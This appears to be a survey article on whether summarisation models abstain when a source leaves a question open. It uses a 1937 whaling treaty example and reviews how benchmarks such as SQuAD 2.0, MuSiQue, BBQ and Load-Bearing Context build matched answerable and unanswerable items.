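# Whether summarisation models abstain when the source does not settle the answer

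## What it means for a summary to abstain

A summarisation model, now usually a large language model, shortens a source text. The source rarely answers every question a reader might have. A clinical note may record a drug without its dose, and a news report may mention an arrest without the suspect's name. The model can leave out the missing detail, include a note that the source does not give it, or fill it in. Abstention means not giving an answer that the source does not support, so the first two options both count as abstention.

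A passage in SQuAD 2.0 illustrates the choice. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced this reading-comprehension dataset, which mixes ordinary questions with questions the accompanying paragraph cannot answer. The passage, from an article on the Endangered Species Act, lists several conservation laws: a 1929 act on migratory birds, "a 1937 treaty" that banned the hunting of right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. One of the unanswerable questions is what the 1937 treaty was called. The dataset also records a plausible but wrong answer, "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which is a phrase of the right type taken from the passage.

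The treaty is the *International Agreement For The Regulation Of Whaling*, signed in London on 8 June 1937. Its fourth article forbids the killing of grey and right whales. The whaling convention of 1946, in U.S. Statutes at Large (1946), cites the agreement by the same name. Here are four invented summaries of the passage.

| Summary | Treatment of the treaty | Term |
|---|---|---|
| "Laws of 1929 and 1940 protected migratory birds and bald eagles." | Leaves it out | Silent omission |
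| "Laws protected birds, eagles and, under a 1937 treaty that the passage does not name, whales." | Reports the gap | Explicit abstention |
| "Laws protected birds, eagles and, under a 1937 treaty called the Bald Eagle Protection Act, whales." | Borrows a name from elsewhere in the passage | Unsupported answer (false) |
| "Laws protected birds, eagles and, under the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling of 1937, whales." | Supplies the real name from outside the passage | Unsupported answer (true) |

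The question about the name is underdetermined because the passage neither states nor implies the answer. If the passage did contain the name, the note in the explicit abstention would be a false report of absence, and a system that declined to answer would be over-abstaining.

Real summaries are often harder to classify than these. Many would repeat that "a 1937 treaty" protected whales without mentioning the missing name, though an attentive reader could still see that a treaty exists and that its name is not given. Hedging is another borderline case. A summary that calls the treaty "possibly the Bald Eagle Protection Act" expresses doubt but doesn't report that the passage lacks the name. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in classifying sentences from models' written reasoning. A sentence qualifies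 only if it states that something is missing or unclear, not if it merely expresses general uncertainty.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

Natural language inference, the study of whether one text follows from another, has standard terms for what a source supports. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines them in its annotation guidelines. A text entails a claim if the claim is definitely true given the text, and contradicts it if the claim is definitely false. The relation is neutral if the text does not contain enough information to decide.

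Bowman, Angeli and colleagues explained the labels to their annotators with a photo caption about two dogs running through a field (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). The caption entails that there are animals outdoors and contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch. It doesn't settle whether some puppies are running to catch a stick, so that claim is neutral.

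An underdetermined claim is the neutral case, where the source neither confirms nor excludes the claim. The treaty's real name is an example. A careful reader would probably call the plausible answer, the Bald Eagle Protection Act, contradicted, because the passage dates that act to 1940 and lists it separately from the treaty. The question is still underdetermined, because ruling out one name does not establish the correct one.

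*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made this difference between claims and questions exact. An entailment test checks whether the text supports a particular answer, while the paper's sufficiency test checks whether it supports any answer at all, and so needs no answer key. The supported answer need not be true, since a source can give a clear answer that is wrong. A text that is inconclusive or contradicts itself counts as insufficient.

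The boundary between neutral and entailed is not perfectly sharp, because all reading draws on some outside knowledge. Bowman and colleagues told annotators to use their knowledge of the world along with the caption, since without it nobody could infer "animals" from "dogs". In an example from Joren and colleagues, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about a train from Paris to Marseille does. A historian of whaling could argue in the same way that a 1937 treaty on right and gray whales must be the London agreement. One workable rule is to admit only knowledge that the source's author could expect readers to have, which includes the location of Marseille but not the title of an interwar whaling agreement. Some cases will stay disputed under any rule. Bowman and colleagues' annotators agreed least about neutral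 pairs, with an agreement statistic (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) of 0.60, against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

### Why a true addition is still unsupported

Whether a source supports a claim does not depend on whether the claim is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that describes water as odourless is correct about water but unfaithful to the passage.

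Keeping the two apart matters in practice because people often read a summary instead of its source. Someone who reads the real treaty name in a summary will wrongly conclude that the passage contains it. They also cannot tell the real name from the borrowed one, because both are written in the same confident prose. A correct answer is not good evidence that a model worked from the text, either. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Much of that presumably came from memory, which can fail without any visible change in the output.

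Researchers disagree about whether a true addition to a summary is a hallucination, the usual word for content that a model makes up. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of such errors, counts any summary statement that is unfaithful to the source, even if it is factually correct. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, agree that in summarisation the source normally determines what is true, regardless of the outside world. But their formal definition sorts claims into true, false and unknown and requires at least one false claim, so adding the treaty's real name, which the passage leaves unknown, would not strictly be a hallucination. Bao and colleagues use a separate label, "benign", for additions that are supported by world knowledge, common sense or reasoning and acceptable to a reader.

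The choice can change which model looks best. On the FaithBench summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, with a rate of 49%. When questionable and benign ones counted too, its rate was 84% and it shared seventh place. (These rates are high because the benchmark concentrates on summaries over which automatic detectors disagreed.)

The term "unsupported answer" avoids this dispute, since it means only that the source does not support the claim. Whether the addition is welcome depends on how the summary will be used. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, a position paper on what summaries are for, accepted that a summary may include background knowledge that the source assumes but does not contain. A summary can also distinguish what comes from the source from what does not, for instance by noting that the passage does not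 name the treaty and then adding the name from other records. This is explicit abstention with a labelled addition, and a scoring scheme needs a rule for it.

### Why silence is hard to judge

Asked the question about the treaty, a question-answering system either gives a name or declines to, and anyone can see which. A general summary, by contrast, answers no particular question, and writing one mostly means leaving things out. Sparck Jones's working definition of a summary is a reduction of the source through selection or generalisation of what is important in it.

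The silent omission in the table could therefore have come about in different ways, all producing the same sentence. The whaling treaty may not matter for the summary's purpose, in which case leaving it out is correct. The model may have processed the passage carelessly and dropped the information about whales, or a tight word limit may have left no room for it.

Omissions are hard to detect even when the source contains the missing fact. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no text to inspect, and that a summary can be incomplete even when every sentence in it is supported. They instead replace one fact in the source with an alternative of the same kind, such as "three quarters" with "two thirds", and use a language model to measure how much less probable the unchanged summary becomes. The drop should be larger for a summary that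 contains the fact than for one that omits it.

With several replacements per fact, this separated omission from coverage on 80 pairs of summaries with scores of 0.764 to 0.825, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best text-only method in the comparison reached 0.640. But adjusting for the effect of harmless rewording lowered the scores to between 0.591 and 0.624, so part of the signal came from wording rather than meaning. The treaty's name is a harder case than any of these because it is absent from both the source and the summary, which leaves no phrase to replace.

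Deciding that an omission is a fault takes a further judgement. In *OmitEHR*, a study of hospital record summaries, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) split the task into deciding whether a sentence of the record belongs in the summary and deciding whether the summary covers it. They estimate the first from what clinicians included in past summaries. They also cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five hallucinations.

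Treating every omission as an error would also be a mistake. *Focus On Facts* (2026) reports on a text-similarity model whose training rewarded keeping nearly every fact. On 1,600 summaries of news articles, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and experts' ratings of consistency fell from 0.21 before that training to 0.02 after it. The model probably gave faithful summaries lower scores for leaving facts out.

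A source leaves more questions open than any summary could list. A report on a treaty, for example, may not mention the weather on the day it was signed. A summary should say that a fact is missing only if the reader is likely to want that fact or to assume that the source contains it.

### Three kinds of shortening

How much a summary may leave out depends on the task. Sparck Jones thought it impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for, and called the general-purpose summary an illusion. She distinguished summaries that cover all the important content from deliberately partial ones. She also distinguished informative summaries, which convey what a source says about a topic, from indicative ones, which only identify the topic. An indicative summary of the wildlife passage might just be "a short history of conservation laws", and it would be unreasonable to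 fault it for not mentioning that a treaty lacks a name.

By default, a general summary can leave out a point that the source does not settle. A tester who counts the omission as an error has to show that the point mattered.

A summary written to answer a query is much closer to question answering than a general summary is. If the user asks which treaties protected whales and what they were called, a summary that mentions only birds and eagles has failed. The proper response is to mention the whale treaty and report that the passage does not name it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as refusal to answer a query and classes ignoring the question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. That rule is sensible where there is a query, but general summaries have none, so the wider definition, not committing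 to an unsupported answer, suits them better.

The remaining kind of shortening is meant for another model. A system may compress a long document so that this reader model can answer questions from it with less computation. The compressed text need not be pleasant to read, and the questions may come only later. If the text keeps the words "a 1937 treaty", the reader model can still establish that the treaty's name is missing. If the compressor deletes all mention of the treaty, the reader model cannot tell whether the source lacked the information or compression removed it.

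Explicit notes about missing information may help here. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models can detect omitted information and found that they did poorly, but that inserting placeholders where content was missing improved their performance substantially. Those placeholders marked removed text rather than facts the source never contained, so it is unclear whether a note such as "name not given" would help a reader model as much. Such notes would also make the summary longer.

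The final answer may also follow looser rules than the compressed text. Joren and colleagues propose that a system answering questions from retrieved documents should ideally answer correctly whenever the documents and the model's own knowledge together suffice, and abstain otherwise. That standard allows a reader model to supply the treaty's name from its own knowledge, but a compressor that adds the name to the passage has still altered the evidence.

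### Abstention for lack of evidence and refusal on safety grounds

Language models also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. Wen and colleagues base abstention on three grounds: whether the query is answerable, whether the model is confident enough in its response, and whether the query and response accord with human values, including safety, privacy and fairness. In their formal model, each ground gets a value between 0 and 1, and the system abstains fully if any of them is 0. Combining the grounds this way is reasonable when designing a chatbot, but a test of a summariser needs to separate them, because the same "I can't help with that" may come from any of the three.

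A question is underdetermined when the source does not settle it, regardless of how confident the model is. A model can be unsure about a question that the source plainly settles, and declining to answer then is over-abstention. Some evaluations already cover only faults in the question or its context. For example, the classifier in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) checks for explicit uncertainty, requests for clarification, and remarks about missing context, ambiguity or false premises.

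A tester can change the source to find out why a model declined to answer. Suppose the tester adds the treaty's real name to the wildlife passage and asks for it again. The model should now give the name if it had declined for lack of evidence, but it will most likely decline again if it had declined because the passage is about killing whales.

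## How paired answerable and unanswerable items are built

The wildlife passage with the treaty's real name and the same passage without it form a matched pair. Both are used with the same question, but only the version with the name settles it. A model that has learned to decline every question would get a perfect score if tested only on the shorter passage, but it would also decline when given the version that contains the answer.

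Such pairs are hard to build in bulk. The builder has to make sure that the shorter source leaves the question open and that nothing else about the item, such as odd wording or a missing topic, reveals the label. Researchers have built pairs by asking people to write unanswerable questions, by deleting evidence from sources and by adding evidence to them. Each method introduces its own clues to the label and its own labelling errors.

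### Questions written by people

The simplest way to make an unanswerable item is to pair a question with the wrong paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues argued that such items are usually too easy to spot. In an earlier dataset they cited, 65% of the unanswerable items contained no phrase of the right type to be an answer, so a program could identify them without understanding the text.

Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 must meet two requirements. The question has to be relevant to the paragraph, because otherwise a program could tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones by counting the words they share with the paragraph. The paragraph also has to contain a plausible answer. For example, if the question is which company someone founded in 1992, some company must appear in the paragraph.

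Paid online workers saw a whole article and wrote up to five unanswerable questions for each paragraph, highlighting a plausible answer to each question. They also saw existing answerable questions as examples. The tutorial showed them how to change a question about the United Nations Development Programme's definition of decentralisation to ask for the local government's definition, which the paragraph does not give. This produced 53,775 unanswerable questions. Roughly half of the questions in the development and test sets are unanswerable.

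Rajpurkar and colleagues then read 100 unanswerable questions from the development set and sorted them by type.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity, number or date swapped | 21% | The passage gives a sea-level projection from a third report, and the question is about the fourth |
| Antonym | 20% | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread, and the question is what made them decline |
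| Mutually exclusive condition | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question is what it gave away unconditionally |
| Negation added or removed | 9% | Pharmacies outsource risky preparations, and the question is what they have never outsourced |
| Impossible condition | 4% | An army left a city and came back, and the question is after which battle it left for good |
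| Other cases where the passage implies no answer | 24% | A study blames a bacterium for the Black Death, and the question is who discovered the bacterium |
| Answerable after all | 7% | A labelling mistake |

These types are not equally useful for testing a summary. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, classes all of them except the mistakes as questions with a false premise. That fits the rainforest question, since the passage describes no decline. It fits the bacterium question badly, because somebody presumably discovered the bacterium and the passage doesn't name them. The treaty question has the same problem. A summary could usefully mention that the text doesn't name the discoverer or the treaty, but it would have no missing information to report about a decline that never happened. A tester who wants to study missing information should probably first select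 the items with true premises.

In 2018, the best system scored 66.3 on the dataset and people scored 89.5, measured by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Always abstaining scored 48.9, because abstaining on an unanswerable question earns full marks. The best system's score was therefore closer to that of always abstaining than to the human score.

The two requirements seem to have caused much of the difficulty. The same system scored 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, 83.0 when the unanswerable items came from pairing questions with other paragraphs of the same article, and 89.6 when they came from simple rules for swapping words. The plausible answers also misled both systems and people. When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the phrase the worker had highlighted, and people's mistakes showed nearly the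 same pattern.

SQuAD 2.0 is no longer much of a challenge for systems built for it. Davis cites a 2019 system with an F1 of 83, and Asai and Choi (2020) report in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* that several systems had overtaken people by January 2021. They also found that one leading system could tell answerable from unanswerable questions with 94.1% accuracy, leaving aside whether its answers were correct. But those systems had trained on thousands of questions written by the same workers, so their training data contained the same kinds of trick as the test. Their scores don't establish that a general language model will abstain when its prompt tells it to.

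Asai and Choi also tested how well a model could predict whether a question was answerable without seeing the paragraph. It reached 63% on SQuAD 2.0, where guessing gives 50%, and 72.7% on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, where always choosing the more common label gives 58.9%. The gains over these baselines are similar, 13 and 14 points, so the SQuAD 2.0 result seems weaker evidence than Asai and Choi took it to be that the workers had disguised their questions well.

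Questions from real searches contain different clues. Asai and Choi looked at 50 examples that both the question-only model and a full system had classified correctly. About a third were too vague or weren't valid questions. Others contained phrases such as "which of the following", which make no sense without a list of options.

Another limitation of SQuAD 2.0 is that its answerable and unanswerable questions share a paragraph but are not matched pairs. They may differ in wording, topic and difficulty, so a model may respond differently to them for reasons other than the missing fact. And because the source is the same for both, a general summary written without seeing any question would also be the same.

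### Removing a link from a chain of evidence

A builder can avoid clues in the question by keeping the question fixed and changing the source. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) does this with questions that take several steps to answer. To answer who succeeded the first President of Namibia, for example, the reader has to find that the first president was Sam Nujoma and then that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. Each question comes with twenty paragraphs, some containing the needed facts and the rest serving as distractors on similar subjects.

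To make the unanswerable version, Trivedi and colleagues pick one step at random and rebuild the set of paragraphs so that none of them contains the answer to that step. If they pick the first step of the Namibia question, they remove every paragraph that names Sam Nujoma. This is safer than removing only the paragraph that annotators marked as evidence, since another paragraph might contain the same fact. They build the new source the same way as the original, so a model can't tell the two versions apart by length. The full dataset has about 25,000 questions, each in both versions.

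Trivedi and colleagues checked for shortcuts by training models that could see only part of each item. They gave a model credit for a pair only if it correctly judged whether the paragraphs were sufficient in both versions.

| What the model could see | Score on answerable questions alone | Score on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Paragraphs only | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Question and one selected paragraph | 35.7 | 2.3 |
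| Everything (best system) | 52.3 | 34.8 |

The zero in the first row follows from the design. The question is the same in both versions, so a model that sees only the question makes the same prediction twice and must be wrong once. The third row is more informative because it shows that a model given one paragraph could often guess an answer but could almost never detect that a link was missing.

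The models in these experiments date from 2021 and learned the task from MuSiQue's training data. A present-day language model may have memorised who governed Namibia, so it could answer even after the paragraphs about Nujoma are removed, and none of these controls addresses that. If the model still answers "Hifikepunye Pohamba", the answer is true but unsupported, which shows that the model did not keep to the source. If it declines, the tester can't tell whether it detected the gap in the source or had never memorised the answer. Giving the model the question without any paragraphs would help to separate these cases.

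### Puzzles with one example removed

*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) uses puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, because they need no outside knowledge. Each puzzle lists phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The solver works out the vocabulary and grammar from these examples and then translates new phrases. The 53 selected puzzles cover 52 languages and have 6 to 38 examples each.

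Each puzzle has two altered versions, one missing a random example and the other missing the most important example. Everything else stays the same, so each altered puzzle is paired with the intact original. Other deletion methods are cruder. In AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, one set of arithmetic problems omits the entire problem statement and leaves only the final question.

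To find the most important example, Majmudar and Filatova count how many questions would lose a word they need. Let S(j) be the set of words that occur in example j and in no other example, and let R(q) be the set of example words that appear in question q or in its official answer. The Question Damage Score of example j is then

D(j) = the number of questions q for which R(q) and S(j) have at least one word in common.

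In a puzzle in Pali, a language of early Buddhist texts, for example, only the third example, "samano tathāgato hoti" ("The philosopher is enlightened"), contains *hoti*, "is". Two of the questions need that word, so a solver can't answer them without the third example. Majmudar and Filatova call a puzzle fragile if at least one of its examples has a score above zero, which is true of 46 of the 53 puzzles. The other seven are robust, meaning that by this measure the solver can do without any one of the examples.

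The measure is approximate because it treats words as indivisible. The third Pali example is also the only one with *samano*, "philosopher", but a good solver could rebuild that form from *samane*, "philosophers", in another example and from other subjects in the puzzle that end in -o. Majmudar and Filatova describe their measure as conservative but concede that it may label puzzles fragile when the solver can recover the missing piece from parts of other words. It can also err in the opposite direction because it ignores word order and grammatical agreement, so a puzzle might keep all its words but lose the only example of a rule.

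As a check, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash assessed whether the original answers were still valid after the targeted deletion. Of the 46 fragile puzzles, Gemini labelled 33 unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT 23. The models almost never labelled the robust puzzles unsolvable. Either the models missed deletions that made fragile puzzles unsolvable, or a fair number of those puzzles remain solvable. The check can't determine which explanation is correct.

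In the main experiment, the same three models received all the puzzles, with instructions to use only the information provided and to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't solve. The scores below are the average share of exactly correct answers, with abstentions counted as zero.

| Model | Abstained on altered puzzles (of 106) | Of these, had attempted the original | Score on originals | Score after targeted deletion |
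|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.406 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 21 | 0.313 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 2 | 0.730 | 0.662 |

Claude abstained on 30 altered puzzles, but it had also abstained on the intact versions of nine of them, so only 21 abstentions could be responses to the alteration. These were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11). Random deletion often removes an example that the solver can spare, so a model that detected the damage should have abstained more often after targeted deletion.

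The small drops in score are less informative than they appear, because the average mixes the damaged questions with many undamaged ones. If a deletion affects two questions out of ten, the score can fall by at most 0.2. The abstention counts have a related weakness, because Majmudar and Filatova report them by puzzle, while the right response to most of the deletions is to write "N/A" for one or two questions and translate the rest. Counts by question would show whether the models ever did this.

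In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on an altered version that it had judged unsolvable as on the original. It scored higher in seven of these, and in one of the ties it scored zero both times. Majmudar and Filatova find the improvements the hardest to explain, but they could be partly chance, since each model attempted each version only once. A gain may also come from questions that the deletion didn't affect.

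Perfect scores are stronger evidence. After the targeted deletion, Gemini answered every question correctly in the Welsh, Swedish and Estonian puzzles, though it had judged all three unsolvable. It most likely filled in the missing words because it knows some of each language. It may also have seen the puzzles, which are on the competition's website. With no examples, the three models still answered between 15% and 27% of questions correctly on average.

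So a model that has read much of the web brings outside knowledge even to sources written to be self-contained. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that the effect of a deletion cannot be interpreted where prior knowledge overlaps with the task. An invented language would be a cleaner test, as would synthetic arithmetic like that in TreeCut, a dataset they describe, where a program generates each problem from a tree of relations and removes one relation. The builder can then prove that the problem is unsolvable, but the source resembles nothing people would want summarised.

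### Passages with one fact added

A pair can also be built by starting with an incomplete passage and adding the missing fact. *BBQ* (2021), a test of social bias in question answering, has 58,492 examples generated from handwritten templates. Each item starts with a short passage about two people from different social groups and a question that the passage doesn't settle. A second version of the passage adds the missing fact in one or two sentences, according to *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026).

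In an example from *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), a board meeting started late because a man and a woman had not arrived, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The ambiguous version includes only this information. The longer version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking the notes, so the man was the secretary. A model that names the woman in the ambiguous version has relied on a stereotype.

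The second version detects models that avoid sensitive subjects altogether. Such a model would always choose "unknown", so it would appear unbiased on the ambiguous passages but fail on the longer ones, where the answer is always one of the two people. BBQ also automatically meets SQuAD 2.0's requirement of a plausible answer, since both people appear in the passage and either could be the secretary.

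The model chooses among three answers: the two people and an "unknown" option. *BBQ* draws the wording of the "unknown" option at random from ten equivalents, including "cannot be determined" and "not known", to guard against a model favouring one particular phrase. Scoring is simple because the tester knows in advance which option means abstention and does not have to interpret free text.

BBQ's format limits what it can show about summaries. The list of answer options reminds the model that it may decline, whereas a model writing a summary gets no such reminder and has to word the abstention itself. The passages are also only a few sentences long, so there is little to shorten.

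The added sentences also create a shortcut. The complete version is always longer, so a model trained on such items could learn to choose "unknown" whenever the passage is short. A builder could prevent this by adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the ambiguous version. The added fact must also settle the answer. In the secretary example, the reader must infer the role from the note-taking. Most people would accept that inference, but a strict annotator might object that managers take notes too.

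Adding a fact to build a pair has an advantage over deleting one because the unanswerable passage stays as its author wrote it. Deletion can leave traces, such as a reference to "the agreement" after the sentence introducing it has been removed, and a model may react to the broken text instead of the missing information.

Builders can also search for a second source, as Mahendru and colleagues (2017) did for an image dataset that Davis describes. For the question of why the ground is wet, they kept a photograph of wet ground and looked for a similar one with dry ground. The question stays the same and the second picture has no editing marks to identify it, but the two pictures inevitably differ in other ways.

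### Questions that nobody can answer

SelfAware and Known Unknown Questions, both from 2023, contain questions that no document would settle. Majmudar and Filatova describe those in SelfAware as speculative, subjective or lacking scientific consensus. Wen and colleagues place Known Unknown Questions under queries whose answers no person or model could know. An invented example is whether people will live on Mars in 2500.

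These datasets test whether a model recognises the limits of what it can know. Davis recalls an exchange, which he attributes to the computer scientist John McCarthy, that illustrates this skill. One person asks whether the President is sitting or standing at this moment. The other does not know and, when told to think harder, knows that thinking will not help. People in the room with the President would know, so the second speaker is recognising a limit on his own information.

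Whether a source settles a question is separate from whether the answer is known. Suppose a newspaper column confidently predicts that people will live on Mars in 2500. A question about what the column predicts has an answer, and a summary that called the matter unknown would misreport the column. The treaty's name is the reverse case, since it is on record elsewhere but missing from the passage.

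To use these datasets for summaries, a tester therefore has to supply the sources. For the Mars question, one source could describe a planned mission without predicting anything about 2500, and a matched one could add a sentence in which the mission's director makes such a prediction. The question would have to ask what the director predicted, not what is true. If a source states outright that nobody knows, the uncertainty is part of its content, and a faithful summary may need to include it.

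Unanswerable questions that come without a source also allow a shortcut. A model can learn to answer "nobody knows" to questions about the distant future or the meaning of life, without comparing the question with a text. This would not help it detect that a clinical note lacks a dose.

### How often the labels are wrong

An annotator can show that a question is answerable by pointing to a phrase in the source. Showing that it is unanswerable is harder to do and to verify, because someone has to read the whole source and find no answer. Annotators are more likely to wrongly label a question unanswerable when the source is long.

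Asai and Choi re-examined 450 questions from Natural Questions that annotators had unanimously labelled as having no answer in the document, and found that 8% did have one. In a similar check of five languages in TyDi QA, a multilingual dataset, with 50 or 100 questions per language, the rate ranged from 1% in Korean to 18% in Bengali. These errors were more common where annotators had to skim a long document. In some cases the system under test had found the correct answer and was marked wrong.

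SQuAD 2.0 uses single paragraphs and has a similar error rate of 7%. That figure comes from only 100 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%. Unanswerable questions make up half of the development set, so if 7% of them are mislabelled, a perfect reader would disagree with about 3.5% of all the labels and score around 96.5%, compared with the 94.1% accuracy reached in 2021.

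The distortion can be much larger for a careful model. Suppose a model gives unsupported answers to 2% of truly unanswerable questions and correctly answers every mislabelled one. With 7% of the labels wrong, the tester would measure a failure rate of nearly 9%, and most of the apparent failures would be correct answers. As models improve, labelling errors account for a growing share of the failures such a benchmark records.

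Labelling errors affect matched pairs more, because one wrong label spoils the whole pair. One of MuSiQue's makers checked 50 items and agreed with 45 of the labels. Some of the five disagreements may have been the checker's mistakes. If all five were labelling errors and no pair contained more than one, 10% of items would be mislabelled and about a fifth of pairs would contain an error.

Other labels are disputable because readers have different background knowledge. Davis observes that many American readers could name the war from a sentence about Union and Confederate forces at the Battle of Olustee. Fewer could name it from a sentence about the Battle of White Mountain, though a Czech audience might do better. He suspects that dataset builders mostly avoid such questions because annotators would disagree about them.

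The label can also depend on which version of the source the model receives. TyDi QA strips tables and information boxes from its Wikipedia pages. Asai and Choi examined factual questions whose answers were missing from the remaining text but available elsewhere. Across five languages, 17% to 43% of those answers, depending on the language, were in a table or box on the same page, so the "unanswerable" label was correct only for the stripped text. A tester who fetches the original pages for a summarisation test would have to label those items again.

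### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What stays constant | Shortcut a model could use | Likely label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0) | The paragraph | Spotting the kinds of twist that the workers put into questions | The paragraph does contain an answer, perhaps in other words |
| Builders remove evidence for one step (MuSiQue) | The question and the number of paragraphs | Recalling the answer from training | A paraphrase or an indirect clue survives in another paragraph |
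| Builders remove one example (Load-Bearing Context) | The questions and all other examples | Knowing the language, or remembering the published puzzle | The solver can rebuild the lost word, or the deletion removes a rule that the measure ignores |
| Builders add the missing fact (BBQ) | The question, the answer options and the start of the passage | Choosing "unknown" whenever the passage is short | The added sentence suggests the answer without quite establishing it |
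| Builders collect questions without a source (SelfAware, Known Unknown Questions) | Nothing, until a tester supplies matched sources | Recognising speculative or subjective topics | Research later settles the question, or the source supplied for it states an answer |

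## Turning question pairs into tests of a summariser

A summariser that receives only the source may never address the question in a matched pair. A tester can deal with this by putting the question in the instructions, trying to answer it from the finished summary, comparing summaries of the source with and without the fact that answers it, or giving the model a form with a field for that fact.

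The treaty passage works for all of these tests. The question is what the treaty was called. The incomplete source is the original passage, which mentions "a 1937 treaty" on right and gray whales but doesn't name it. The complete source adds the name: "a 1937 treaty, the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling, prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales".

### The question as the summary's brief

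The most direct test is to request a summary that answers the question. The tester sends the model each source separately, with an instruction such as "Summarise what the passage says about the 1937 treaty, including its name", and then classifies how each summary treats the name. A good summary gives the name if the source is complete and states that the passage doesn't give it if the source is incomplete.

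*From Single to Multi* (2024), a study of errors in multi-document summaries, includes a test of this kind. The researchers paired each of 250 samples with a subtopic that fitted the documents' theme but wasn't discussed in them. They told the models to write "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. The models still wrote summaries on some of these subtopics, and did so more often as the number of documents grew. However, the samples weren't matched pairs, and the models are now two years old.

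A brief of this kind specifies which fact matters, so the test is close to ordinary question answering with a longer answer. The brief can distort the result by encouraging abstention, as when it supplies a phrase like "No insights found", or by discouraging it, as when it asks for the treaty's name and so implies that the passage contains one.

The scoring also needs a category for summaries that don't address the question. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025), a judge model decides whether a summary answers the question correctly, answers it wrongly or explicitly states that it can't answer. A summary that describes the whale treaty without addressing the request for its name fits none of these categories.

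### Questions put to the finished summary

The tester can instead hide the question from the summariser. The model is given an ordinary instruction to summarise each source. A reader model then receives the question and the summary, but not the source, and either answers or returns "unanswerable". The tester compares the reader model's response with the answer key.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to measure how much of a document a summary covers. A language model writes 6 to 12 questions about the document, and a reader model tries to answer them from what the summary explicitly states. The coverage score is the fraction of questions the reader model can answer. To test abstention, the tester would replace the generated questions with the question from the matched pair.

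This test comes closer to normal use, because the summariser isn't told what the tester is looking for. Its main weakness is that the reader model should return "unanswerable" both for a summary that never mentions the treaty and for one that mentions "a 1937 treaty that the passage does not name". A second question, such as whether the summary states that the name is missing, would distinguish omission from explicit abstention.

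The reader model also makes mistakes. It may give the treaty's real name from its training data even though the summary doesn't, and the tester would then blame the summariser for the reader's addition. Running the reader on a summary with the treaty cut out would expose this. The tester should also run the reader on both sources, and drop the item if the reader fails to give the name from the complete source or gives it for the incomplete one.

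The choice of questions also matters, since nobody expects a summary to cover everything. NewsQA, a 2017 dataset, offers one way to find questions that people would really ask. As Rajpurkar and colleagues describe it, paid workers wrote questions about a news article after seeing only a summary of it. 9.5% of the questions were labelled as unanswered by the full article, but Rajpurkar and colleagues found that some of those labels were wrong and that other questions were out of scope, such as requests for a summary.

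That is a poor yield for anyone building a large dataset, but the questions are useful for testing summaries because each came from someone who had read a summary and wanted to know more. NewsQA left the unanswerable questions out of its final dataset, so a tester would have to collect new ones the same way.

### Summaries of the source with and without the fact

A tester can also run the test without asking the model a question. The model summarises the complete and the incomplete source under identical instructions, and the tester compares the two summaries. If the name appears in the summary of the complete source, the tester checks whether the other summary has nothing in its place, a note that the name is missing, or another name.

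Published tests that run matched pairs through a free-text summariser in this way are hard to find and may not exist. The closest work covers separate parts of the procedure. Karkehabadi and colleagues alter one fact in a source, but they measure how probable an existing summary is under each version instead of having the model write a new one. When they deleted the fact instead of replacing it, the change in probability scored 0.731 to 0.787 at distinguishing summaries that covered the fact from those that omitted it, where 0.5 is guessing. Deleting unrelated text gave 0.493 to 0.527. So the models responded to the loss of one particular fact, but the experiment can't show what they would have written without it.

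Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Semantic Text Relations*, had GPT-4.1 paraphrase passages from SQuAD and remove selected information. They kept only the passages from which a language model could still answer the questions meant to remain answerable. They used these passages to test whether programs could recognise how two texts relate, for instance that one contains all the information in the other. The same passages could be given to a summariser.

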